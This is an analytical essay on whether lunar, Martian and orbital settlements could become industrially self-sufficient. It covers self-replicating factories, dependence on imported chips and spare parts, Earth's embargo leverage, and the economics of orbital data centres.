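*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a lunar factory that could build copies of itself, which one team designed during a ten-week NASA study of space automation in 1980. A rocket would land a 100-tonne "seed", and robots would spend a year unpacking it into a disc 120 metres across, roofed with solar cells. Mining robots would then dig soil around the edge. A chemical plant would separate the soil into elements, and workshops would turn these into parts for other robots to assemble.

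The seed would make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, so the factory would double in size every year. After ten working years, including one spent unpacking, it would be 512 times the size of the original seed.

According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), the team's figure of 100 tonnes was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. It lay between earlier estimates of 15 to 107 tonnes for partly self-copying lunar factories and 433 tonnes for an interstellar one. The team did not get the figure by adding up a parts list, but its separate estimates of the subsystems totalled between 63 and 146 tonnes. Machinery for making electronics accounted for only a few tonnes of that, whereas the small frontier fab described earlier would weigh about 5,500 tonnes.

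The 1980 seed design also assumed only 80 percent closure, so a fifth of each new factory would come from Earth (Metzger, 2016, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*). Doubling from 512 seeds would then require importing 10,240 tonnes in one year, or about 100 Starship loads.

### Why the last few percent are the hardest

Freitas and Gilbreath require closure of matter, energy and information, which means a factory has to make its own parts, power itself and control itself. A factory that imports no hardware still depends on Earth if operators there steer its robots.

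Parts are difficult because each gap in the list tends to open others. Suppose a factory can't make 1,000 of its parts. Its designers add machines to make them, but those machines contain new parts that the factory can't make either. If each missing part brings in *r* new ones on average, the full list comes to

1,000 ÷ (1 − *r*)

The designers have to provide for 2,000 parts if *r* is 0.5 and 10,000 if it is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the list of parts never ends. A steel bracket adds little to the list, because the foundry that casts it can also cast much of another foundry. The collector mirror in an EUV machine adds more, because it needs specialised equipment that a factory would use for almost nothing else. Earth's economy shows that the list can end, since its machines make all its other machines, but Freitas and Gilbreath say that nobody knows the minimum size of such an economy.

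Scarce elements cause a similar problem. The amount of soil that a factory has to process for each kilogram of product is

element's share of the product ÷ (its share of the soil × fraction recovered)

Soil on the Moon's dark plains is 13.2 percent iron and contains 14.4 parts per million of copper. If a plant recovers 93 percent of each metal, it needs about 4 kilograms of soil to supply the iron for a kilogram of product that is half iron. If one part in a thousand of the product is copper, supplying the copper takes about 75 kilograms of soil. The plant can extract every ingredient from the same soil, so the total it needs is the amount for whichever ingredient requires the most soil.

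A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product to reach full closure, while the 1980 team's 18-element design would need 45 kilograms. But either could pass 90 percent closure with 14 kilograms or less. Freitas and Gilbreath therefore suggest that it may be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 percent and import the rest as "vitamins", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

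These soil figures don't measure how hard a part is to make. Silicon is a fifth of lunar soil, so by this measure a processor would rank among the easier things to produce.

### Six generations of lunar industry

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016; first appeared in 2013) proposes starting with much less than a complete factory. The first machines on the Moon could not copy themselves, but they would make cruder machines, which would then make gradually better ones. Earth would supply whatever the Moon could not yet produce.

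| Generation | New local products | Main imports | Electronics made locally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Water, gases, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Complete machines | None |
| 2 | No new materials | Robots, boxes of electronics | None |
| 2.5 | Plastics, rubber, some chemicals, simple electronic components | Robots, boxes of electronics | A little |
| 3 | Circuit boards, more chemicals, simple fabrics | Chips; computers, motors and sensors for robots | 90% |
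| 4 | Advanced materials, lithography machines | Chips, including those for the lithography machines | 95% |
| 5 | Chips, complete robots | A few electronic parts | 99% |
| 6 | Everything it needs | None | 100% |

The first shipment weighs about 7.7 tonnes. It contains a power station, five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. The second generation of machines is 2.5 times as heavy for the same work because its alloys are poor. By the fourth generation, local machines weigh no more than the originals.

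In one version of the model, the factories run at half speed, and the industry stays near 100 tonnes until it can make everything itself. Earth has to land 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years, and the result is a 156-tonne industry with 60 robots. At full speed, the Moon receives 41 tonnes and ends up with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. (Metzger's later summary gives 100,000 tonnes for this case, which looks like a confusion with the number of robots.)

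### If the chips always come from Earth

Metzger and colleagues also ran the model without any local chipmaking. The mass launched from Earth then grew exponentially along with the industry. They conclude that within a few decades, launching the chips alone would become too expensive.

The first shipment shows where this burden starts. Its listed electronics add up to 390 kilograms, or 5 percent of the total. The true share is a little higher, because the list gives no electronics for the power station. For a growing industry,

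imports per year = import share × yearly growth × mass of the industry

with replacements for worn-out parts on top.

If the import share is 5 percent when all the electronics come from Earth, it falls to 0.5 percent once the settlement makes 90 percent of its electronics, and to 0.05 percent at 99 percent. Bare chips weigh even less. The processor silicon in a 130-kilogram server with eight H100s weighs about 12 grams. Even if chips make up a thousandth of the mass of electronics, which is a high estimate, they are only 0.005 percent of the industry's mass.

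The table shows yearly imports, in tonnes, for an industry that doubles every year.

| Imports | Share of new mass | 156-tonne industry | 40,000-tonne industry | 10-million-tonne industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in the 1980 seed | 20% | 31 | 8,000 | 2,000,000 |
| All electronics | 5% | 8 | 2,000 | 500,000 |
| A tenth of electronics | 0.5% | 0.8 | 200 | 50,000 |
| A hundredth of electronics | 0.05% | 0.08 | 20 | 5,000 |
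| Bare chips | 0.005% | 0.008 | 2 | 500 |

An off-world industry of 40,000 tonnes would need 20 Starship loads a year to import all its electronics. Eight years later, it would pass 10 million tonnes and need 5,000 loads a year, or five if it imported only bare chips.

Metzger and colleagues are right that exponential growth eventually makes even a small import share a heavy launch burden, but this could take a long time. If an industry doubles every year, cutting its import share by a factor of ten postpones any given launch burden by 3.3 years, and cutting it by a factor of a thousand postpones it by ten years. If the industry doubles once a decade, the same thousandfold cut postpones it by a century.

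Even the largest estimate of bare-chip imports, 500 tonnes a year, looks affordable to transport. Metzger and colleagues took $10,000 per kilogram as a typical launch price to low Earth orbit and assumed that landing one kilogram near a lunar pole means launching four. On those assumptions, transporting the chips would cost $20 billion a year, or $2 for each kilogram of equipment the industry added.

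### Light imports and leverage

Earth can have a lot of leverage over an off-world industry that imports very little. If every new machine needs a controller chip, Earth can stop 40,000 tonnes of growth by withholding two tonnes of chips.

However, something that light is also easy to stockpile. A stock lasts for

log₂(1 + stock ÷ (import share × mass of the industry))

doublings. A 40,000-tonne industry with 100 tonnes of bare chips in store could double 5.7 times before it ran out. Ten times the stock would allow only nine doublings. For an industry that doubles every year, an embargo would therefore start to hurt within a decade. One that doubled every ten years could carry on growing for most of a century, as long as the stored chips still worked and it didn't need too many of them for repairs.

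AI computing is a special case because chips are what the settlement wants more of. The servers for the cluster of 100,000 H100s discussed earlier would weigh about 1,600 tonnes and draw up to 125 megawatts. A power supply using the lunar reactors described earlier would weigh nearly 19,000 tonnes. A settlement that built the power supply and imported the servers would reach 92 percent closure by mass for the whole installation, but Earth could still block the installation by refusing to sell the servers.

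The settlement might go further and make everything except the chips, though it would also need a packaging line to join the processors to their memory. The bare processors would weigh about 150 kilograms, and their memory perhaps another 100. A quarter of a tonne is easy to hide in a large cargo, so a government that wanted to stop such a shipment would do better to control sales at the fab than to inspect rockets.

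### Testing the model

Metzger and colleagues describe their assessment as very rough and meant mainly to start a discussion. It leaves out the cost of developing the technology and of paying people to operate the robots from Earth. Some of their choices are cautious, such as retiring most machines after one generation and ignoring the savings from building larger plants, but other assumptions matter more.

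**Printer speed.** The fastest growth requires each 3D printer to produce half a kilogram of parts an hour. Commercial printers at the time produced 0.10 to 0.15, and at that speed each generation could need ten years to build the next, or 60 years for six generations. Adding printers helps only up to a point, because they have to be copied too. A 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour, 70 percent of the time, needs six months to produce its own weight. (The paper gives three months, which seems to be an arithmetic error.) Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most parts in them, which should reach a kilogram an hour. That is plausible for brackets and housings. Some wire-fed metal printers on Earth now lay down several kilograms an hour, though the parts are coarse and need machining.

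Sunlight matters about as much. If solar power is available 40 percent of the time instead of 70, the industry ends up less than a tenth as large.

In the early generations, people on Earth control the robots. A signal takes about 2.5 seconds to go to the Moon and back, so the operators work with a simulation and the robots copy what they do. By the last generation, the robots have to learn tasks with only loose supervision. Metzger and colleagues relied on a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec that robots would learn like mice by 2030 and reason like people by 2050. Abstract reasoning has come much sooner than he expected, while reliable robot hands have lagged behind.

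If assembly on the Moon takes three times as long as planned, Earth has to send more robots at the start, and the launched mass rises from 41 to 83 tonnes. The settlement could avoid the extra mass by taking another six to eight years, so slow robots wouldn't stop it from growing. On Mars, signals from Earth take 3 to 22 minutes each way, so the robots would need to be autonomous or have people nearby from the beginning.

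Metzger's evidence that automation is ready includes a Japanese factory where robots build about 50 other robots a day and can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. The factory is a good example of automated assembly, but it can buy chips and materials from the rest of Earth's economy, which a lunar factory under embargo could not do.

Lithography is the model's weakest point. Metzger and colleagues put targets of 90, 95, 99 and 100 percent for local electronics into the model but did not calculate what equipment would be needed to meet them. The plan sets aside 80 tonnes of construction machinery and 10 tonnes of metal for dust-free laboratories, but the small frontier fab would weigh 35 times as much as the entire 156-tonne industry. It would fit within the 40,000-tonne version, taking up about 14 percent of the mass.

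The paper predicts that, after a few more decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. Building them on Earth is difficult, and ASML needs 5,100 suppliers to do it. In the last generation of the model, the average machine takes eight robot-weeks to assemble. If an EUV lithography machine with 100,000 parts took no longer, a robot working day and night would have 48 seconds to find, fit and check each part.

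Metzger and colleagues expect the first lunar chips to have fewer transistors in the same area than Earth's chips, but to be good enough for local machinery. Lunar chips would catch up with Earth's in later generations that the model does not cover. Full closure in the model therefore means that the industry can supply its own needs with simple chips. It would still have to import accelerators if it wanted frontier compute.

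In 2016 Metzger called the modelling simplistic and warned that it could prove far too simple if hardware broke down with nobody there to repair it. He therefore assumed that the industry would grow up around a crewed lunar base. He roughly estimated that the base and the industry together would cost less than 30 percent of the International Space Station partners' combined civil space budgets. He had hoped the model would lead to a larger study, but that study had not been funded.

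### Vacuum tubes instead of chips

Alex Ellery, whose inventory of lunar materials the previous section described, would avoid the problem by designing machines without microchips. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, Ellery (2016) calls a chip foundry "totally infeasible" as part of a self-copying system because it costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 physical and chemical processes. He tries to find one small set of materials, parts and processes that can make everything. In his design, electric motors drive the printers, mills, pumps and excavators, and the electronics use vacuum tubes.

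Ellery proposes controlling the machines with artificial neurons made from simple circuits. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and switches its output according to the total. His group built a two-neuron circuit that steered a small robot around obstacles. The group had not yet printed such a circuit or a complete motor. Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement* says early versions of the machines might still get their electronics, motors and sensors from Earth.

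If this worked, Earth could not stop the growth of mines and power stations by withholding chips. But it would not give the settlement frontier AI. In a circuit of this kind, every weight needs its own component, so a trillion-weight model built from one-gram resistors would need a million tonnes of them. The weights would also be fixed when the circuit was made, so other hardware would have to train the model first.

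The machines may need better computers than vacuum tubes can provide. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, regards self-copying machines as a near-term prospect but says that a self-copying probe would need sufficiently capable AI to function. For a factory on the Moon, that AI could run on Earth and send instructions by radio. Earth could then halt the factory by ending the transmissions, so the settlement would depend on Earth for instructions instead of chips.

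Ellery deliberately leaves one import in the design. The factory needs chlorine to make silicone plastic for insulating the motors, but chlorine is scarce on the Moon, so Earth would send it as ordinary salt. The factory would recycle most of it, but each new copy of the factory would need its own supply. Ellery calls this the "salt contingency" and intends it as a safeguard against machines that multiply out of control.

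Even a cheap, simple import like salt can give leverage, but that leverage is limited. Without new salt, the factories could not multiply for long, but existing ones could keep working until they had lost too much of the salt they already held. A settlement could also stockpile large amounts of salt in advance. On Mars the safeguard would hardly work, because the soil contains plenty of chlorine.

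### A probe that carries its chips

Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, propose a spacecraft that would mine asteroids, print metal parts and assemble new spacecraft with a robotic arm. It could reproduce 47 of its 70 kilograms. The other 23 kilograms include computers, sensors, radios and solar cells. The first probe would carry extra sets of these from Earth, and the copying would stop when they ran out.

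The probe would reproduce 70 percent of its mass (67 percent before rounding), but most of that is its own mining and printing equipment. An ordinary probe without that equipment would weigh 25 kilograms, so each copy saves only two kilograms of launch mass. Borgue and Hein think such a probe could be ready within ten years. They estimate that the design would begin to pay off after about 17 copies, or after seven if the probe reproduced 75 percent of its mass. However, they count only launch costs, and developing it would probably cost more than developing an ordinary probe.

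The method would help AI even less. Solar cells and computers are both on the list of things to bring, so such a factory could supply a data centre with little beyond racks, brackets and frames for its solar panels.

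## How long would settlements depend on spare parts?

An industry that makes 95 percent of its own machinery by mass will still stop if it can't replace a worn seal or a failed sensor. The best evidence on how often such parts fail in space comes from the International Space Station, where crews have been repairing equipment for 26 years.

### What the station uses

NASA's *Solving the Challenges of Long Duration Space Flight with 3D Printing*, a page from about 2019, puts yearly deliveries of spare parts to the International Space Station at more than 3.2 tonnes. The station held another 13 tonnes in storage, and NASA kept 18 tonnes on the ground, ready to fly. The yearly deliveries equal less than 1 percent of the station's mass of about 420 tonnes.

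By weight, the spares aboard the station would last about four years, but a spare is useful only if it can replace the part that broke. In June 2024 the station had no replacement pump for its urine-recycling system, so the crew had to store urine until a pump arrived later that month, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024). A crew on Mars could have to wait nearly three years for a replacement.

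The Inspector General found that more than 95 percent of 619 parts on the station had gone at least as long between failures as engineers originally predicted. Life support has a worse record. In *International Space Station Operational Experience and its Impacts on Future Mission Supportability*, Owens and de Weck (2018) found that 18 percent of 50 life-support parts failed more often than predicted, and 6 percent failed more than four times as often as predicted. The worst was a urine pump, which broke down nine times in a little over nine years and had a failure rate nearly 7.8 times the original estimate.

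The International Space Station depends on Earth for diagnosis as well as parts. Cirillo, Goodliff and colleagues, in *Supportability for Beyond Low Earth Orbit Missions*, note that engineers often learn why a unit failed only after they take it apart on Earth. Astronauts can swap a circuit card in one of the station's flight computers, which avoids sending up a whole new computer. They have had less success with soldering, a skill that technicians on Earth take years to develop.

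Even without an embargo, a settlement with ageing machines would have trouble getting spare parts as suppliers closed or stopped making them. Some makers of parts for the International Space Station are already winding down production because the station is due to retire in 2030. Collins (2026), the company that maintains NASA's spacesuits, agrees with auditors that some of the original suppliers may no longer make the parts or even exist, because the suits have been used for decades longer than intended.

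### How engineers size a stock of spares

Suppose a part fails at random, at a steady average rate, and a settlement expects *m* failures before the next delivery. If it has *n* spares, the chance that it will need more is

1 − e⁻ᵐ × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2! + … + *m*ⁿ/*n*!)

This is the Poisson formula. To get *m*, engineers multiply the part's failure rate by the number of copies in use and the length of the gap. They usually add an allowance for crew mistakes and false alarms.

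If a pump fails every 13 months on average, *m* is 2 over the 26 months between Mars launch windows. A settlement with two spares would run out 32 percent of the time, compared with 0.45 percent for a settlement with six.

A habitat has many kinds of part, though, and the chance of having enough spares of every kind is the product of the chances for each kind. For a 99 percent chance overall with 100 kinds, each held to the same target, the chance for each kind has to be about 99.99 percent (the hundredth root of 0.99). The table gives the number of spares needed of each kind, assuming every kind fails as often as the pump.

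| Chance of having enough of everything | 1 kind | 10 kinds | 100 kinds | 1,000 kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 99% | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 |

For a 99 percent chance of having enough spares of every part, a settlement with 100 kinds of parts needs 900 spares to cover about 200 failures. Stocking spares for parts that rarely fail is even more wasteful. If each of the 100 kinds failed only once in 22 years, the settlement would still need three spares of each, or 300 in total, and would use about ten. Cirillo and colleagues report a similar estimate for the station, where more than 95 percent of spares, apart from those for planned maintenance, will never be used.

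More reliable parts therefore reduce the need for spares less than one might expect. If the pumps in the table failed half as often, the settlement would need six of each kind instead of nine. Using the same part in many places can help more. Ten different pumps need 80 spares in total at 99 percent, while ten copies of one pump need only 31, because any spare can replace any pump. Designers have found it hard to share parts this way because each team wants a part that suits its own machine.

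The formula also assumes that engineers know the failure rate. Suppose they think *m* is 2, but it is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The average is still 2, but the chance of running out with six spares rises from 0.45 to 1.7 percent. If the pump failed 7.8 times as often as predicted, as the station's urine pump did, six spares would almost certainly run out.

Owens and de Weck allow for this uncertainty in their estimates for a 1,200-day Mars mission. A life-support system weighing 1.4 tonnes needs 9.7 tonnes of spares for a 99.5 percent chance of having enough. With the failure rates that engineers assumed before the station had used the equipment, the figure would have been 14.3 tonnes. The heavier stock would also have carried a 6.8 percent chance of a shortage, rather than the 0.5 percent its planners expected, because it would have included too many spares for reliable parts and too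 few for unreliable ones.

A settlement that tried to leave Earth's supply chain early would probably have many of the wrong parts in its first stockpile, because it would be using new machines in unfamiliar conditions. Several years of ordinary deliveries would let it learn which parts break.

### Mars One and the growing colony

Mars One, a Dutch venture announced in 2012, planned to send four people on a one-way trip to Mars at every launch window. It went bankrupt in 2019 without launching anything, but its plan is still useful because a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out what such a colony would need. *An Independent Assessment of the Technical Feasibility of the Mars One Mission* (Do, Ho, Owens, de Weck and colleagues, 2014) lists 117 kinds of equipment and sizes the spares for a 99 percent chance of having enough.

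The first crew would need 13.5 tonnes of spares for 26 months if it grew its own food, or 10.4 tonnes if it ate food from Earth. Growing food takes lamps and other equipment that also break, so the colony would replace one import with another of about the same weight. Extracting water, oxygen and nitrogen on Mars would save much more weight. About 1.8 tonnes of equipment and spares would produce more than 22 tonnes of supplies in two years, if the technology, then still immature, performed as assumed.

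Spares grow with the colony because every new crew brings its own life support, which then needs parts at every launch window. For the version with local food, the cargo arriving with crew number *c* is roughly

38 + 13.5 × *c* tonnes

The 38 tonnes are mostly equipment for the next crew. The first crew arrives with about 52 tonnes and the fifth with just over 100, and by then spares make up more than 60 percent of the load. If no more crews came, the 20 colonists would still need about 67 tonnes of spares every 26 months.

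More reliable equipment would do little to change this. When the team doubled the time between failures for every component, the mass of spares fell by only about 15 percent. A later version of the analysis, *An independent assessment of the technical feasibility of the Mars One mission* (Do, Owens and colleagues, 2015), concluded that the plan was not feasible as described. By the fifth crew, launching only part of the necessary equipment and spares would cost about half of NASA's annual budget.

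Bas Lansdorp, the head of Mars One, disputed some of the team's findings but not this one. "The major challenge of Mars One is keeping everything up and running," he said, according to Popular Science's *MIT Students Claim Astronauts Will Starve On ‘Mars One’ Mission*.

*Comments on the MIT Assessment of the Mars One Plan*, published by NASA, agrees that spares are a large and increasing burden but fairly objects to the numbers because the station's life support was built for weightlessness and does not suit Mars. Equipment designed for Martian gravity might be simpler. The colony could also pool spares between habitats, which the MIT team mostly left out. The team also assumed landers that carry 2.5 tonnes each, while a single Starship could bring all 67 tonnes.

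For a colony of 20, the weight of spare parts is a much smaller problem than it looked in 2014, but it becomes a serious one again if the colony grows. At 3.4 tonnes per person, a million people would need 34,000 Starship loads of spares at every launch window. A real city would share equipment far more efficiently, but it would have to cut the weight per person enormously or make most of its own parts.

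### What printers can and can't replace

Printing parts on site reduces the stock a settlement needs, because one material can become many different spares. In the earlier example, 100 kinds of part that rarely fail needed 300 finished spares. If a printer could make them all from one material, enough material for 18 parts would give the same 99 percent assurance. Owens and de Weck favour printing for this reason, and Do and colleagues recommend developing printers that use Martian materials.

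The first printer, built by the American company Made In Space, reached the station in 2014. It melted plastic thread and laid it down in layers to make dozens of parts, including a ratchet wrench from a design engineers sent up from the ground. NASA compared the parts with ones printed on Earth and found that weightlessness had no effect large enough to matter to an engineer. A second printer made some useful items, including part of an antenna and an adaptor to hold a probe in an air outlet of the oxygen generator. In 2019 the station received a machine for recycling waste plastic into new thread. A European printer followed in 2024 and made the first metal part in orbit, from stainless steel wire.

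These are brackets, tools and housings. The parts that most often stop a machine are harder:

| Part | Why a printer can't make it |
| --- | --- |
| Seals | Ridges between printed layers leave gaps for air or liquid, and the rubber has to stay elastic for years |
| Bearings | The balls are hardened steel, round to a fraction of a micrometre; printed metal is rough by several micrometres |
| Sensors | Many need thin films or small chips, and someone has to calibrate them against a reliable standard |
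| Power electronics | They switch large currents with chips of silicon or silicon carbide, which come from a fab |

A workshop with grinders and furnaces could finish some printed metal to the accuracy of a bearing, but those machines have bearings too.

Cirillo and colleagues checked the idea against the station's records. Between 1998 and 2010 its crews carried out more than 1,500 unscheduled repairs, and few if any could have used parts made in space. Most of the repairs were to electronics, fluid systems and chemical equipment. But the station wasn't designed for printed parts, and the finding assumes the manufacturing methods of the time. Designers could shift more of a machine's wear onto simple parts that a settlement can print, and separate the electronics from their heavy cases so that only a small card has to come from Earth.

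A printer would then save a lot of weight but leave the settlement almost as dependent as before, although lighter imports are easier to stockpile.

### How many people would independence take?

Someone also has to do the work. Jean-Marc Salotti, a French engineer, estimated in 2020 that 110 people could survive on Mars without help. He compared the time that settlers have with the time that essential jobs take. In his model, the hours each person must spend on a job are

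hours for someone living alone ÷ *n*ᵅ

where *n* is the number of settlers and α describes how easily they can share the result. Oxygen production has an α of 0.7, so 100 people each spend a twenty-fifth of the time that a hermit would. Building a habitat has an α of 0.3, so each person's share falls only to a quarter. Salotti added up the jobs and found that they first fit into the available time at 110 people.

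Salotti's calculation seems to contain a slip. He allows 42 percent of people's time for sleep, meals and washing, which should leave 58 percent, but he uses 42 percent as the time left over. He then removes a quarter of that for people too young or old to work. Correcting the slip would lower his answer.

The guesses about hours matter more. If every job took twice as long and α averaged 0.5, the settlement would need 440 people. At an average of 0.3, it would need about 1,100. Salotti also assumes that settlers could make solar cells, vehicles and spacesuits from local materials without computers or robots, and that a modern society would follow only after centuries. His 110 people might survive, but they would have no frontier compute.

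Elon Musk has long said that a self-sustaining Martian city would need about a million people. Such a city would have to rebuild Earth's industrial base and survive if the ships stopped coming for any reason. The figure is a round number, not the result of a published model, and it may be too low for a city that makes its own AI accelerators. ASML's workforce alone, not counting its suppliers, would be one in 23 of the inhabitants. Robots and AI could greatly reduce the number of people needed, but they would also add to the machines that need chips and spare parts.

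Kelly and Zach Weinersmith, a biologist and a cartoonist, object to the whole timetable in their 2023 book *A City on Mars*. Nobody knows whether people can safely conceive, carry and raise children in Martian gravity, and a settlement where they can't will always depend on immigrants. Sealed ecosystems have barely been tested, and the eight people who entered Biosphere 2 in Arizona in 1991 needed extra oxygen during their two-year stay. The Weinersmiths also doubt that a small town could support a modern economy, since even large countries rely on trade. They would prefer decades of research before a large number of people are sent at once.

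The biological objection applies less to a data centre run by robots, but the economic objection applies to any settlement, because robots also need bearings and power electronics.

### Cutting off air to cut off computing

If a government stopped all shipments to a crewed settlement, it would endanger the settlement's life support as well as its computers. The spares formula gives an idea of how quickly parts would run out. Suppose a Martian settlement has just stocked nine spares for each of the 100 kinds of part in the example. If the next delivery comes on time, the settlement has about a 0.5 percent chance of running out of at least one kind. If it misses one delivery, the chance rises to 56 percent, and if it misses two, it will almost certainly run out.

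Running out of one part would not necessarily kill anyone. Mars One's plan included a second life-support unit, and crews can strip less important machines for parts. A data centre would be an obvious source, because its pumps, fans and power converters might fit other machines if designers had planned for that. A general embargo could therefore reduce the settlement's computing well before anyone ran short of air.

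But the government imposing the embargo couldn't be sure of that, because it would not know exactly which spares the settlement had left. If the settlement were on Mars, the government could not evacuate people or send a forgotten part until the next launch window. Other countries might refuse to join an embargo that could suffocate civilians. The settlers might also expect the government to give in first, in which case the threat would not change their behaviour.

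The International Space Station offers some evidence that governments are reluctant to use this kind of power. The NASA Office of Inspector General reports that the station relies on Russian engines to maintain its altitude and orientation, and that Russia and the United States carry each other's crew members under a barter agreement. This cooperation continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, despite heavy Western sanctions. But each side needed the other to keep its own people safe, and an early settlement would have much less to withhold from Earth.

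A narrower embargo would let through life-support parts and block accelerators. It would be easier to defend, but inspectors would have to decide whether to allow parts with two uses, such as a coolant pump that can serve either a greenhouse or a server hall. If they allowed them, the settlement could keep its existing data centre running longer.

These difficulties mostly disappear if nobody lives there. Earth could let an uncrewed data centre fail without endangering anyone. A settlement that wanted protection from an embargo would have a reason to put people near its computers and make both depend on the same parts.

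## Would imported chips be enough?

Companies have started putting uncrewed data centres in orbit, with chips, solar panels and radiators all from Earth. They aren't trying to escape Earth's supply leverage, but their plans are the best guide to how long imported accelerators would last in space and what they would cost to deliver, and therefore to whether a stockpile could replace a fab.

### What companies are putting in orbit

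Starcloud's 2025 test satellite weighs 60 kilograms and carries a single H100. The company eventually wants to dock modules of about 40 megawatts each to a central spine with a huge solar array. It raised $250 million in August at a valuation of $2.3 billion (Dina, 2026, *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*). Its harder problem is booking launches after SpaceX retires the Falcon 9 in 2028, since the obvious replacement is Starship, and SpaceX is a competitor.

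The first 12 satellites of China's Three-Body constellation are advertised as performing a combined 5 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, about as many as two or three H100s. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, describes the constellation as part of a broader Chinese military and intelligence strategy. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025, with plans to launch two prototypes by early 2027. The project would fly satellites carrying Google's TPUs in tight clusters.

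SpaceX has by far the largest plan. On 25 November the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which assigns radio frequencies in the United States, approved its million-satellite network, called Starmind. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX has to deploy only one satellite by November 2033, but 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040. The approval is therefore weak evidence about how soon the network will exist. The satellites will be 70 to 75 metres across and orbit at 500 to 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*).

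The first satellite will carry Kyber Galaxy, which Udinmwen says is one third the size of Nvidia's normal 72-GPU system. Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* puts the launch in late 2027. If 100,000 satellites each carried a 72-GPU system, they would hold 7.2 million GPUs.

### What launch has to cost

The main attraction of orbit is sunlight. Forethought estimates that a solar panel on a satellite that follows the line between day and night produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth. But the panel and everything it powers have to be launched. Forethought put the launch price at about $1,500 per kilogram in May 2026 and worked out how far it would have to fall.

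| Launch price per kilogram | How Starship could reach it | What it would make competitive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About $250 | Reuse each booster about 10 times and discard the upper stage | Solar power in orbit, against off-grid power on Earth |
| About $100 | Reuse both stages about 10 times | A complete orbital data centre |
| About $50 | Reuse both stages about 25 times | Solar power in orbit, against any source on Earth |

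Forethought estimates that one gigawatt of computing over five years would cost a total of $37 billion to $43 billion on Earth. In orbit, it would cost $48 billion at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30 billion at $50. Chips and other computing hardware account for $25.6 billion in every case. The two lower orbital estimates also assume lighter hardware, so cheaper launches explain only part of the drop.

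At the time of Forethought's analysis, Starship had flown 11 times. SpaceX had reused a booster but had not yet recovered an upper stage, which has to survive temperatures above 1,400°C on its way down. American regulators also capped Starship at 145 launches a year, enough to put about half a gigawatt of computing into orbit. The timing of any expansion is very uncertain, and Forethought's scenarios differ widely. In the slow one, 1,095 launches in 2031 carry up about 4 gigawatts. In the fast one, up to 100 gigawatts are in orbit by the end of 2030.

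These thresholds mark when a company could make money, but they matter less to a buyer who will pay extra for independence.

### Heat, radiation and dead chips

Many people assume that cooling rules out data centres in space, because a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. For a flat panel that radiates from both sides, the heat lost per square metre is

2εσT⁴ − heat absorbed from the Sun and Earth

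where ε describes how well the surface radiates (0.92 for a suitable white paint), σ is a physical constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At 20°C the panel gives off 770 watts and absorbs 137, so it gets rid of 633. At 40°C it gets rid of 866.

Forethought estimates that light carbon-fibre panels could shed about 175 watts per kilogram, including their plumbing, compared with 13 for the radiators on the International Space Station. The panels would make up about 13 percent of a data centre's mass. Nobody has flown radiators this light on this scale. But even with radiators as heavy as the station's, the extra cost at $100 per kilogram would be about $3.5 billion per gigawatt, or a tenth of the total.

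Radiation damages chips gradually, and engineers measure the accumulated dose in rads. At an altitude of 550 kilometres, behind 10 millimetres of aluminium, a chip receives about 150 rads a year. When Google tested one of its TPUs with a proton beam, the first irregularities appeared in the high-bandwidth memory at 2,000 rads, a dose that would take about 13 years to accumulate in that orbit. Google saw no permanent faults up to 15,000 rads, and NASA found no permanent failures in Nvidia GPUs at 6,000. These tests covered only a few chips, but the margin is comfortable.

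This margin disappears at higher altitudes. At 800 kilometres the yearly dose is 1,000 to 2,000 rads, and Forethought expects chips at 800 to 1,000 kilometres to start degrading within a year or two even with shielding. SpaceX's licence includes some altitudes in this range. Stockpiling chips in orbit therefore involves a trade-off between drag and radiation. A satellite at 500 kilometres needs propellant from Earth, because thin air would otherwise drag it down within a few years. A satellite at 1,000 kilometres would stay up for centuries, but its memory would fail long before then.

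Radiation would also flip hundreds of bits a day in the memory of an H100 in low Earth orbit, but standard error correction would repair nearly all of them. Forethought estimates that 0.01 to 0.1 errors per GPU per year would go uncorrected. A cluster of 29,000 GPUs would therefore have one such error every 3 to 30 hours, which is tolerable because operators regularly save their progress and can restart from the last copy.

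At low altitudes, ordinary breakdowns will probably remove more hardware than radiation does. Forethought bases its figure of a 9 percent yearly loss on a cluster of 16,384 H100s that Meta used to train a language model. The cluster had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, and Meta traced 220 of them to faulty GPUs or GPU memory. If each of those 220 failures had permanently removed one GPU, the yearly loss would have been 9 percent. Counting all 419 failures the same way gives 17 percent.

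Forethought describes its figure as covering radiation and mechanical faults as well, but it only counts chips that failed in a building on Earth. Conditions in space could raise the failure rate. The long-run rate could also be lower than the figure suggests, because some of the faulty GPUs could be repaired and new hardware often fails more in its first months than later. Data from 54 days of use is weak evidence about the tenth year, when wear might raise the rate again.

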